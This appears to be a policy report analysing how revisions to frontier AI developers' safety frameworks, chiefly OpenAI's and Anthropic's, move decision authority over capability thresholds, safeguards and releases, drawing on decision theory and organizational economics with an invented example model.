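# Revisions that move decision authority within frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

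## Who decides what under a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a policy that an AI developer publishes about severe risks from its most capable models. It describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and the protections the developer expects to have in place before it releases such a model or develops it further. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publishing a framework was at first voluntary, but a California law, Senate Bill 53, now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with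 it.

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments". If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a described level of ability, the developer promises stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry when it can give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI promises not to release a model at that level until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. At the higher Critical threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development.

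Someone has to judge whether the "if" condition has been met. METR lists nine elements that recur across the twelve policies. By METR's reading, nine of the policies include capability thresholds, while all twelve include some account of who oversees the policy and a procedure for updating it.

### One model, from evaluation to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the whole sequence in public view in August and September 2026, starting with evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and chained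 them into working attacks.

Next came the capability determination, the decision whether a model has reached a threshold. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it satisfies either of two conditions, one of which is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. Test scores do not settle whether a browser and an operating system can represent "many" systems. OpenAI concluded from the evidence as a whole that Astra had reached the threshold. Its framework allows this, since the determination draws on test results but also "reflects holistic judgment". A determination can also be inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had passed a threshold.

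The safeguard determination is the decision that the protections in place are sufficient for the model's capabilities. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The Preparedness Framework has no general pass mark for judging whether such a result is good enough. Staff set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and an advisory group then judges whether the safeguards as a whole reduce the risk enough.

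After a favorable answer, the model still needs a deployment decision, which covers use inside the company as well as release outside it. When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, it planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work at first to a small group of testers, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day. Before that, the company had restricted the model's internal use for an initial period, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). So one model can need several deployment decisions, and the number may grow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning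 run, which would put a decision point well ahead of release.

The fourth decision is later review of the safeguards. Under its framework, OpenAI reviews whether safeguards are still sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Such a review would reopen the safeguard determination, whereas the September entries in the system card's change log only amend the published record. In those entries, OpenAI expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish and corrected scores from a misconfigured health evaluation.

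The September 1 announcement attributes nearly all of these judgments to "we". OpenAI believed that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient, but it did not name the person or body that reached either conclusion. Outsiders have to consult the framework, which shows only who has the formal authority to decide.

The fifth decision is who may amend the framework itself. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with an outside trust. At OpenAI, an advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. That recommendation goes through the same process as any other, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. Whoever can amend the framework can, in principle, reassign all the other decisions.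 OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so the division of labor in the April 2025 text may not last.

### Six kinds of decision authority

In this report, "decision authority" covers six different rights over any of the five decisions, so asking only who decides is too coarse for arrangements like these.

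To propose is to raise a question for decision, such as by asking for a release or drafting an amendment. To recommend is to give advice that the decider must receive but may ignore. To decide is to give the answer that takes effect unless somebody else intervenes. OpenAI's framework clearly separates recommending from deciding. Its advisory group recommends, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The leadership can act without the group's participation because the group cannot "filibuster".

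A person or body can block a decision if it can stop the decision before it takes effect, including by withholding a required approval. Blocking rights can be conditional. Anthropic's board and outside trust must approve a risk report when the decision to move forward relies in major part on "marginal risk analysis", the argument that the company's own systems add relatively little to risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. Whether the argument played a major role is a judgment call, and the policy leaves judgment calls on its interpretation to the safety officer. Blocking rights can also exist outside the framework document. OpenAI's board committee can require mitigations up to halting a release, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), but the April 2025 framework mentions only the committee's rights to review decisions and demand information.

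To reverse is to undo a decision already made. For a model already on the market, this is a weaker right than blocking, since withdrawing the model does not undo what users did with it before then. To be informed is the weakest of the six, and its value depends heavily on timing, because a board that hears beforehand can object even without a formal right to block. Under an earlier Anthropic policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, the chief executive and the safety officer told the board and the trust of a decision to proceed "before moving forward". In the July 2026 text, they do so promptly after approving the risk report.

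A few people and bodies usually hold decision authority under a frontier safety framework. A safety officer is an executive charged with carrying out the framework, and an advisory group of senior staff reviews the evidence. The chief executive often makes the final decision on deployment. The board, or a committee of it, sits above the chief executive, and some developers also have an outside trust, a body independent of management with certain powers over the company. The legal department may also have a role, particularly where a developer keeps a second document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published such a document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, and it sits alongside the company's Preparedness Framework. The general counsel is among the executives who can propose updates to the new document, according to the news site Blockport (*OpenAI releases Frontier Governance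 Framework for enterprises*).

An invented case shows how far the rights can spread. Suppose a developer has built a model called Heron and divides authority over it like this:

| Decision | Propose | Recommend | Decide | Block | Reverse | Be informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has Heron crossed a threshold? | Evaluation team | Outside experts | Advisory group | Nobody | Chief executive | Board committee |
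| Are its safeguards sufficient? | Safeguards engineers | Advisory group | Safety officer | Nobody | Chief executive | Board committee |
| May the company release it? | Head of product | Advisory group | Chief executive | Board committee | Full board | Outside trust |
| Do the safeguards still hold after release? | Any employee | Advisory group | Safety officer | Nobody | Chief executive | Board committee |
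| May the framework change? | Legal department | Safety officer | Full board | Outside trust | Nobody | All staff |

The head of product asks to release Heron. The advisory group recommends a delay for one more round of testing, but the chief executive can go ahead anyway. The board committee can stop the launch if it acts in time. After the launch, only the full board can withdraw Heron. The outside trust learns what happened but has no formal way to change it. Six parties have a right over this decision, and an organization chart with the chief executive at the top would show almost none of these rights.

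### What counts as an authority shift

An authority shift is a revision that changes who holds a piece of decision authority, either toward more independent control or away from it. Anthropic (2026) made a fairly pure one on April 29, 2026, with version 3.2 of its policy. The outside trust gained the right to call for external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers, and regular briefings for the trust became a formal requirement. There is no threshold change in the company's log for that version. Four weeks later, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and there is no new decision-maker in the log entry. This second revision is a changed threshold, because it altered the test for models and left the rights of the people who apply it as they were.

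Two other changes, replacing the person in a role and renaming the role, are easier to confuse with an authority shift. A role is a set of rights, and an authority shift changes those rights, while a new holder or title alone leaves them the same.

Appointing a new person to a role does not change the role's decision rights. Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's safety officer in October 2024, as the company announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, but this by itself moved no rights between roles. The change may well have mattered, since two people can weigh the same evidence differently, but a company cannot reasonably treat every appointment as a revision of its safety policy.

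Renaming a role matters least of the three changes if it is only a renaming, but outsiders often cannot tell whether it is. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Knowing whether the team still exists, or under what name, would not show whether authority moved. Under the April 2025 framework, the advisory group makes the capability determination based on a report that others prepare. OpenAI could reorganize the people who prepare the report without changing anyone's formal rights, or it could use the same reorganization to give the determination to someone else. Outsiders could find out which happened by filling in a table like Heron's for before and after the change and comparing the cells.

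Some cases are borderline under the definition. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms. A revision that moved the right of appointment would leave all six rights over the five decisions in place, but it could substantially change the group's independence. Delegation is also borderline, because it can change who decides without any revision. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the chief executive to designate someone else to make final decisions.

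### The screening question, and the puzzle

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026, some of them comprehensive revisions and others close to copyediting. Fully reviewing every edit would be slow and mostly wasted effort. A screening question is a yes-or-no question that a reviewer asks of every proposed revision to decide whether it needs fuller review. A "yes" means that somebody should look more closely before the revision takes effect, not that the revision is bad. The question has to be quick to answer, and it should rarely let an important revision skip fuller review.

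A reviewer could screen revisions by asking whether they change the wording of a capability threshold or its safeguards. That question would catch Anthropic's version 3.3, but it can miss a revision that moves decision authority. Suppose Heron's developer proposes a single edit, under which the board committee that could block a release will only be informed of it. The wording of every threshold and safeguard stays the same, so the reviewer answers "no" and the edit goes through without a closer look.

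Changing who applies a threshold, or leaving nobody who can overrule them, may change the decision even if the threshold's wording stays the same, because applying it takes judgment. There is a respectable case for letting the revision through, since Heron has the same abilities as the day before, the evaluation team runs the same tests, and the advisory group compares the results with the same sentence. But that case depends on the threshold needing little judgment to apply, which is hard to square with developers' own accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

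## Why the same threshold can yield a different decision when the decider changes

Like Anthropic, other developers acknowledge that applying a threshold takes judgment. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google expects its assessments to "often involve some level of subjective analysis". It also weighs its mitigations as a whole and in proportion to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, routine pre-deployment tests measure only proxies for a dangerous ability. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Anthropic leaves developers room in how they evaluate thresholds and acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

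For example, a model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if AI progress doubles in speed and it is "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Two competent people could look at the same data on progress and disagree about whether that is plausible. Even if they agreed on how likely it is that a model has crossed the threshold, they could disagree about how high that probability must be to justify holding the model back. Test results would do little to settle this second disagreement, because it depends on how bad each person thinks it would be to hold back a model that hasn't crossed the threshold or to release one that has.

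### A cutoff that belongs to the decider

A short calculation from decision theory makes this precise. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. The decider can release the model as it is or hold it until it has stronger safeguards. Holding a model that has not crossed is a needless delay, which costs D. Releasing a model that has crossed is a wrong release, which costs H. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, then, releasing costs pH and holding costs (1 − p)D, so the decider should hold the model when

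pH > (1 − p)D, which is the same as p > D/(D + H).

D and H represent how bad the decider considers each error, and only their ratio matters. Suppose Heron's developer moves the capability determination from the advisory group to the chief executive. The advisory group thinks a wrong release is nine times as bad as a needless delay, while the chief executive thinks it is three times as bad. Based on the evidence, the probability that Heron has crossed the threshold is 0.15, which nobody disputes.

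| | Advisory group | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong release (H) | 9 | 3 |
| Cost of a needless delay (D) | 1 | 1 |
| Cutoff, D/(D + H) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Expected cost of releasing at p = 0.15 | 1.35 | 0.45 |
| Expected cost of holding at p = 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Decision | Hold | Release |

The advisory group holds back Heron and the chief executive releases it, though both apply the same text to the same evidence and neither misreads the threshold. At this probability, anyone who thinks a wrong release is less than about 5.7 times as bad as a needless delay will release the model.

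The two deciders disagree only when p, the probability estimated from the tests, is between 0.10 and 0.25. At 0.02 or 0.90, they would make the same decision. The importance of shifting authority therefore depends on how many models fall within that range. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out the research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that such cases are becoming more common, at least for that threshold.

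A developer could partly solve the problem by writing the cutoff into its framework. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A rule like that lowers the cutoff for every decider, but someone still has to decide how small a probability counts as ruled out. Even with a numerical cutoff, deciders would have to use judgment to estimate the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, because no test measures it directly. Two people who both accept a cutoff of 0.10 will decide differently if one puts the probability at 0.05 and the other at 0.15.

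Some frameworks also let the decider adjust H and D. When Google assesses the remaining risk of misuse, it may consider how little its own release adds to the risk from other public models, which lowers H. Google may also accept less than the recommended level of security if it judges that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks, which amounts to a higher D.

The numbers in the Heron example are invented, and so is the assumption that the chief executive is the less cautious party. A chief executive who worries about a catastrophe could have a lower cutoff than a committee of engineers who are proud of their safeguards. The formula shows that changing the decider can change the decision, but it does not predict the direction, and nobody has measured D or H for the people who hold these roles. The formula also includes harm to outsiders only as far as the decider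 cares about it. A company that delays needlessly loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, while much of the damage from a wrong release would fall on outsiders.

### Adding a second signature

If a release needs more than one person's agreement, the result also depends on how independently they judge. Suppose Heron's developer requires both the chief executive and the safety officer to sign. When a model is dangerous, the chief executive wrongly approves it 30% of the time and the safety officer 20%. If they judge independently, they both wrongly approve in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. If the safety officer always signs whatever the chief executive has signed, the figure is 30%, and the second signature adds no protection. If the safety officer follows the chief executive half the time and judges independently the other half, the figure is 18%.

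Suppose a revision removes the safety officer's signature. Wrongful approvals rise from 6% to 30% if the officer had been judging independently, but don't change if the officer had merely been following. A reviewer who reads only the framework cannot tell which case applies, because the edit is the same in both.

Requiring a second signature also holds back more safe models. If each signer independently holds a safe model by mistake 10% of the time, both approve it in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, so the pair wrongly holds 19% of safe models. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) prove in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that, for a committee of fixed size, requiring more approvals lets fewer bad projects through but also rejects more good ones.

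Whether a second signature is worth requiring again depends on how bad each mistake is. Imagine 100 models, of which 15 have crossed a threshold. The safety officer alone would, on average, wrongly release 3 and needlessly delay 8.5. Requiring the chief executive's signature as well reduces the wrong releases to 0.9 but raises the needless delays to about 16. The second signature therefore prevents 2.1 wrong releases but adds 7.65 needless delays, so only someone who thinks a wrong release is at least 3.6 times as bad as a needless delay would favor it. With the weights from the earlier example, the advisory group would want both signatures, while the chief executive would sincerely think one was enough. A person's cutoff therefore affects both the decisions they make under the framework and the amendments they are likely to support.

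Sah and Stiglitz reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They summarize a pool of projects by the ratio of the expected loss from its bad projects to the expected gain from its good ones. The ratio equals one when a randomly chosen project would break even, which is the same condition as p = D/(D + H). If the ratio is above one and members approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones, the best rule requires more than a majority. If the ratio is below one and members reject good projects more often than they approve bad ones, the best rule requires less than a majority. At p = 0.15, the ratio is about 1.6 with the advisory group's weights and 0.5 with the chief executive's.

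The model is about honest mistakes. Its committee members have equal ability and the same goals, and each reports only a yes or a no. Their votes can differ because each member has incomplete information. The model leaves out the possibility that one signer wants the release more than the other does.

### Separating those who propose from those who approve

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen ask how organizations survive the conflict of interest that arises when the people who make important decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They divide a decision into four steps: initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (checking the results and setting rewards). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control".

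They hypothesize that such organizations survive partly by giving management and control of the same decision to different people. One person can manage some decisions and control others, but should not have exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. Accountants have long followed a version of this rule, under which the employee who bills customers should not also receive or record their payments.

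In Heron's case, the head of product proposes the release, and the chief executive ratifies it unless the board committee objects. Suppose a revision let the head of product approve "minor" releases alone. The thresholds would be the same, but for those releases one person would hold both management and control, and would presumably also decide what counts as minor.

Fama and Jensen support their hypothesis by comparing large corporations, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits. They find much the same arrangements in all four, including hierarchies in which higher levels ratify and monitor the proposals of lower ones, and a board at the top that can fire senior managers. Their argument rests on the premise that the organizations that survive are those that deliver what customers want at the lowest price while covering their costs.

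That makes it weaker support for safety frameworks than it first appears. In this theory, separation mainly protects people with a financial claim on the organization, such as shareholders. The victims of a wrong release may have no such claim and no say in who sits on the board. The conflict of interest is arguably worse in their case, so the reasons for separation should apply more strongly. However, the evidence from survival carries over less easily, because competition regularly punishes companies that waste their owners' money but has had little chance to weed out those badly organized to prevent a rare catastrophe.

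### The right to decide and effective control

A second signature adds no protection if the signer simply follows someone else. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why a person with the right to refuse might still defer. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions, and they argue that information separates the two.

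In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose a project, and neither knows at first what any project is worth. The superior can investigate, at a cost to herself, and learns the answer with probability E. The subordinate learns it with probability e. If the superior is informed, she picks her favorite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favorite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. She accepts the recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse. Before the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

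EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The second term is the share of decisions in which the board rubber-stamps the staff's proposal. If the board fully understands one case in five (E = 0.2) and the staff are informed in nine cases out of ten (e = 0.9), the board controls 20% of the decisions and the staff control 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, although the board has the formal right to decide them all. In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to propose anything. If the board becomes so busy that E falls to 0.1, the staff's share rises to at least 81%.

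Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates. An overloaded superior has less time for each case, and an urgent decision leaves little time to investigate. When several superiors share the benefits of intervening, each has less reason to do so, and requiring them all to agree makes intervention harder still. They also observe that outside directors who wait for the documents usually rubber-stamp the annual report. A safety committee that receives evaluation results the evening before a launch is in much the same position.

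In the model, moving formal authority has a real effect even if the informed party gets its way regardless of who holds that authority. A superior who gives up the right to decide also investigates less, because she can no longer impose a better option if she finds one. If Heron's developer downgraded its board committee from blocking releases to hearing about them, the committee would lose its veto and much of its reason to study the evidence.

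A formal right to decide can be useful even to someone who knows very little. Aghion and Tirole consider a superior who knows that one of the projects would do her real harm, but not which one. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. Similarly, a board that could not interpret a single cybersecurity benchmark could still withhold its approval until staff had shown that a particular disaster could not happen. This works only if the evidence is verifiable, which is hard to achieve when the developers themselves describe their assessments as subjective.

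Formal authority at the top also has drawbacks. Subordinates put in less effort when they expect a superior to overrule them. If their interests differ enough from hers, they may also withhold information that would help her investigate, because a better-informed superior is more likely to intervene. An agent who can't be overruled doesn't have this worry. A board that gains a veto over releases may therefore get less information from the people who run the tests.

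Aghion and Tirole also analyze an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project later at some cost. She then steps in only when the project is bad enough to justify that cost. Withdrawing a released model is expensive because customers already depend on it. Replacing a right to block with a right to reverse would therefore increase the number of mediocre decisions left in place, even if the same board holds both rights.

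### Leaving the decision to the better informed

If staff know more than the board, the board might do better to let them decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a superior in this position often should delegate. An adviser who wants a somewhat different outcome will slant the advice, and a superior who expects this will discount it, so some of what the adviser knows never reaches the superior. Delegation avoids this loss, but the decision then leans toward the adviser's preferences. The superior still benefits as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

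This is the most serious theoretical challenge to the assumption that more oversight means better decisions. There seems to be a large gap in expertise in frontier AI, as the first half of the condition requires, since few outside directors can assess an exploit chain or a virology test. It is much harder to say whether the people involved share the same goals, as the second half requires. Evaluators may want nearly the same thing as directors, but a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date may not.

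The result also depends on the form of the model. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, shows that the advantage of delegation over a veto does not hold in another reasonable model. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject*, study decisions with only two possible answers, which is closer to a release decision than Dessein's setting, where the decider can choose any point on a scale. They find that when the superior has no information of her own, listening to advice leads to the same outcome as handing over the decision. The adviser recommends some doubtful projects along with enough good ones that the superior does best to accept every recommendation. More bad projects are accepted when the adviser is more biased.

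If that is right, taking a decision away from an uninformed board changes little in the short run, and the bias of whoever advises the board matters a lot. But all of these models are about what is best for the superior, or for the organization she represents. A board that cared only about profit could follow Dessein's advice perfectly and still release AI models that the public would want it to withhold.

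### The case for one accountable executive

Some people would give the whole decision to one accountable executive, because committees are slow and responsibility in them is easy to lose. Suppose that the chief executive and the safety officer each take less care because the other is also checking, and that their rates of wrongful approval rise from 30% and 20% to 50% and 45%. Together they would wrongly approve 22.5% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the safety officer working carefully alone. Aghion and Tirole find the same free-riding among multiple superiors.

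Dessein argues in *Why a Group Needs a Leader* that committees often make better decisions when members propose and debate options but a leader decides than when the majority decides, because members waste less of the debate on pursuing their own advantage. Dessein adds that it may also help to guarantee members a "right to voice" by having someone other than the leader run the discussion. An advisory group that recommends and a chief executive who decides come fairly close to this design, especially if the chief executive does not chair the group.

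There are also reasons to doubt that requiring more approvals is generally better. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compare hierarchies, in which every level must approve a project, with "polyarchies", in which one approval is enough. They judge the conditions that favor polyarchies to be more plausible. That may well be true for ordinary investments, where missing a good project is a real loss and a bad one is survivable. If either of Heron's two independent signers could approve a release alone, they would wrongly hold only 1% of safe models but wrongly approve 44% of dangerous ones.

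Even Fama and Jensen think it is efficient for one person to both manage and control a decision when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in a few people and too hard to pass on. They also expect a company's own managers to be the most influential members of its board, because they know the business best. A developer could plausibly argue that only a handful of its staff understand a new model well enough to judge it. But in Fama and Jensen's account, the organizations that combine the two roles successfully are mostly small firms. The deciders there are also the main owners, so they bear the losses from their own mistakes, and no executive could bear the losses from a catastrophe.

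The argument for a single decider is strongest when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the same two signers are responsible for a dangerous model already on the market, and the chief executive recognizes the danger 70% of the time and the safety officer 80%. They withdraw the model in 56% of cases if both must agree, and in 94% if either can withdraw it alone. Requiring a second signature makes a release safer but a withdrawal less safe, so the number of approvers in a framework is a poor guide to how cautious it is. That also depends on what happens to the model when they disagree.

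Accountability also depends on someone discovering the mistake. An executive who needlessly delays a model will hear about it from customers, investors and competitors within weeks, but one who wrongly releases a dangerous model may hear nothing for years if nobody misuses it, and may even get credit for the launch. An executive who learns mainly from such feedback would gradually worry more about delays and less about wrong releases, and the cutoff would rise without any change to the framework.

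## Anthropic's framework texts, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) uses the two-signature design described above, in which the chief executive and the safety officer both sign. Anthropic calls its safety officer the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The outside trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose five members have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they can select and remove some of the board's directors, and eventually a majority. The trust therefore has some power over the directors who approve the policy, even where the policy gives the trust only a right to information.

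Anthropic put nine versions of the RSP into effect between September 2023 and July 2026. From the second generation onward, the holders of the same two roles sign, but Anthropic has changed what they sign, when the board and the trust learn of it, and what either body can do in response.

### Version 1.0 and the choice of tests

Version 1.0 took effect on September 19, 2023, and relied on evaluations that Anthropic specified in advance. Version 2.0, effective October 15, 2024, replaced them with an "affirmative case", a written argument that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic wrote in the change log that its most accurate tests changed so often that this approach was more practical "than to have our Board of Directors pre-approve evaluations". So the board apparently approved the tests under version 1.0 but no longer did under version 2.0.

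A right to approve tests in advance suits a board that knows little about the science, because the board can decide what counts as evidence before anyone knows which launch the evidence will delay. The board receives an affirmative case together with the results, and few directors have the expertise to judge it. But tests written into a policy go out of date. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. If every better test needs an amendment, staff will be tempted to keep using worse ones or to ignore the policy.

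Anthropic logged the board's loss of this right under a heading about testing. A separate entry on accountability covered the RSO's expanded duties, more internal critique and more input from outside experts, but not the board's loss. Anyone searching the log's headings for governance changes would have missed it.

The RSO's duties grew in the same month that Jared Kaplan took over the role, so it would be hard to tell whether any change in the RSO's later decisions came from the new duties or the new person.

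### The Capability Decision and the Safeguards Decision

In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programs and split its AI research threshold in two. In version 2.2, it narrowed the range of insiders its security measures had to stop. It logged no change to who makes decisions in either revision, so the text of version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, can reasonably represent versions 2.0 through 2.2 on that point.

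That text has two separate decision procedures. The first, the Capability Decision, follows comprehensive testing. A model needs this testing if it is notably more capable than the last one tested, if six months of post-training improvements have accumulated, or if the RSO asks for it. Staff then write a Capability Report, in which they argue that the threshold is sufficiently far away and make recommendations about deployment. The report goes to the chief executive and the RSO, who "make the ultimate determination" as to whether Anthropic has "sufficiently established" that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, and who "decide any deployment-related issues". If they decide to proceed, they share the decision, the report and any feedback with the board and the trust "before moving forward".

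The Safeguards Decision applies to a model that needs stronger protections. Staff write a Safeguards Report on each required safeguard, and the same two executives determine "whether we have satisfied the Required Safeguards". They again decide on deployment and tell the board and the trust before going ahead. Anthropic must re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, but the text does not specify who does this.

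In both procedures, experts inside and outside the company comment on the reports, mainly to inform later improvements to the method. For "high-stakes issues", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer "will likely" ask for comments before deciding, but this is not a commitment. The experts therefore have a weak right to recommend, and they may be able to use it only after the decision.

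The policy entitles the board and the trust to be informed but gives them no power to refuse. It sets no minimum notice period, so an email sent an hour before launch would technically satisfy it. A director who objected would have to rely on the board's ordinary powers over management.

The burden of proof was a stronger constraint on the chief executive and the RSO. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If it then could not show that its safeguards were sufficient, the policy required it to restrict deployment and further scaling. In terms of the earlier calculation, these rules set a fairly low cutoff for holding a model back. The two executives judged whether the evidence was good enough, and the policy determined most of what happened next.

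They could, however, approve interim measures in place of the required safeguards if the measures offered "the same level of assurance" and were faster or simpler to implement. They only had to share the plan with the board and the trust. Judging that two different sets of protections are equivalent is itself a difficult safeguard determination.

The RSO alone could also order a comprehensive assessment, limit further training of a model that was only just below a threshold, and make judgment calls on interpretation. Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, however, Anthropic would follow the judgment of either the RSO or the chief executive.

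Neither procedure covers a disagreement between the two signers. Anthropic had to assume the worst unless it could show otherwise, so a disagreement might well have counted as a failure to show it, in which case Anthropic would have withheld the model. But the RSO is a "designated member of staff" who presumably works under the chief executive and may tend to defer to them.

### One approval instead of two

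Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, merged the two procedures. Anthropic now writes a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Staff experts draft the report, and "separate internal reviewers" look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the RSO then give final approval and "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and any resulting plans for deployment or development.

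The report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any thresholds and whether its protections meet the corresponding standards. These questions used to be decided under their own procedures, but now the two executives approve the report as a whole. They could both find the risk assessment adequate while disagreeing about whether the model has crossed a threshold, so their approval settles less than the earlier determinations did.

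The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. Version 3.0 presents many of the stronger protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The Risk Report explains whether the remaining risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Some firm limits remain, including commitments to keep existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and, in certain circumstances, to delay development if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. Otherwise, the chief executive and the RSO now weigh costs and benefits instead of applying a rule. This gives them considerably more discretion, although no right passed from one person to another and a reviewer comparing only job titles would see no difference.

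Version 3.0 no longer guarantees the board and the trust advance notice. It requires prompt notice after a Risk Report is approved, which may come before or after a launch. The notice is tied to each report instead of each decision to proceed. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis, but the policy does not require sending that discussion to the board or the trust first.

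Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto, but only over decisions to move forward in which marginal risk analysis "plays a major role". Version 2.2 had included the same reasoning in a footnote, which said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The footnote was attached to the rule on amending the policy, which suggests that lowering the safeguards would have required the board's approval and consultation with the trust. Version 3.0 applied the reasoning to individual decisions, where it is easier to use, but required the trust's approval rather than just consultation. This appears to be the trust's first right under the RSP to block anything.

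When Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies "partly" on marginal risk analysis, it must add material on its competitors to the report. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only when the analysis plays a "major role". If the analysis plays a smaller role, the decision stays with the chief executive and the RSO.

The RSO role also narrowed. Version 2.2 made the RSO "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly through the policy, while version 3.0 makes the RSO responsible for implementing the policy. Version 3.0 removed the RSO's discretionary rights to order a comprehensive assessment and to limit training, along with the procedures those rights belonged to. It moved the duty to tell the board about serious noncompliance from the RSO to the company generally. It also lets staff report noncompliance to an executive who does not report to the RSO,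 which makes the system less dependent on one person.

In version 2.2 of the RSP, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government entity when a model needed more than the baseline protections. Version 3.0 does not include an equivalent commitment, though Anthropic keeps separate documents for its legal obligations.

The table sets out the main rights in each version. "Same" means the same as in the column to its left.

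| Right | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 | Versions 3.2 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of capability tests | No board approval, which version 1.0 apparently required | Same | Same |
| Capability determination | Chief executive and RSO "make the ultimate determination" | No separate decision; they approve a report that discusses it | Same |
| Safeguard determination | Chief executive and RSO decide "whether we have satisfied the Required Safeguards" | No separate decision; they judge "the adequacy of the risk assessment" | Same |
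| Deployment decision | Chief executive and RSO "decide any deployment-related issues" | Chief executive and RSO decide "any downstream deployment or development plans" | Same |
| Board's part in these decisions | Informed "before moving forward" | Informed "promptly" after approval; must approve if marginal risk "plays a major role" | Same |
| Trust's part in these decisions | Informed "before moving forward" | Informed "promptly" after approval; must approve if marginal risk "plays a major role" | Same, plus regular briefings |
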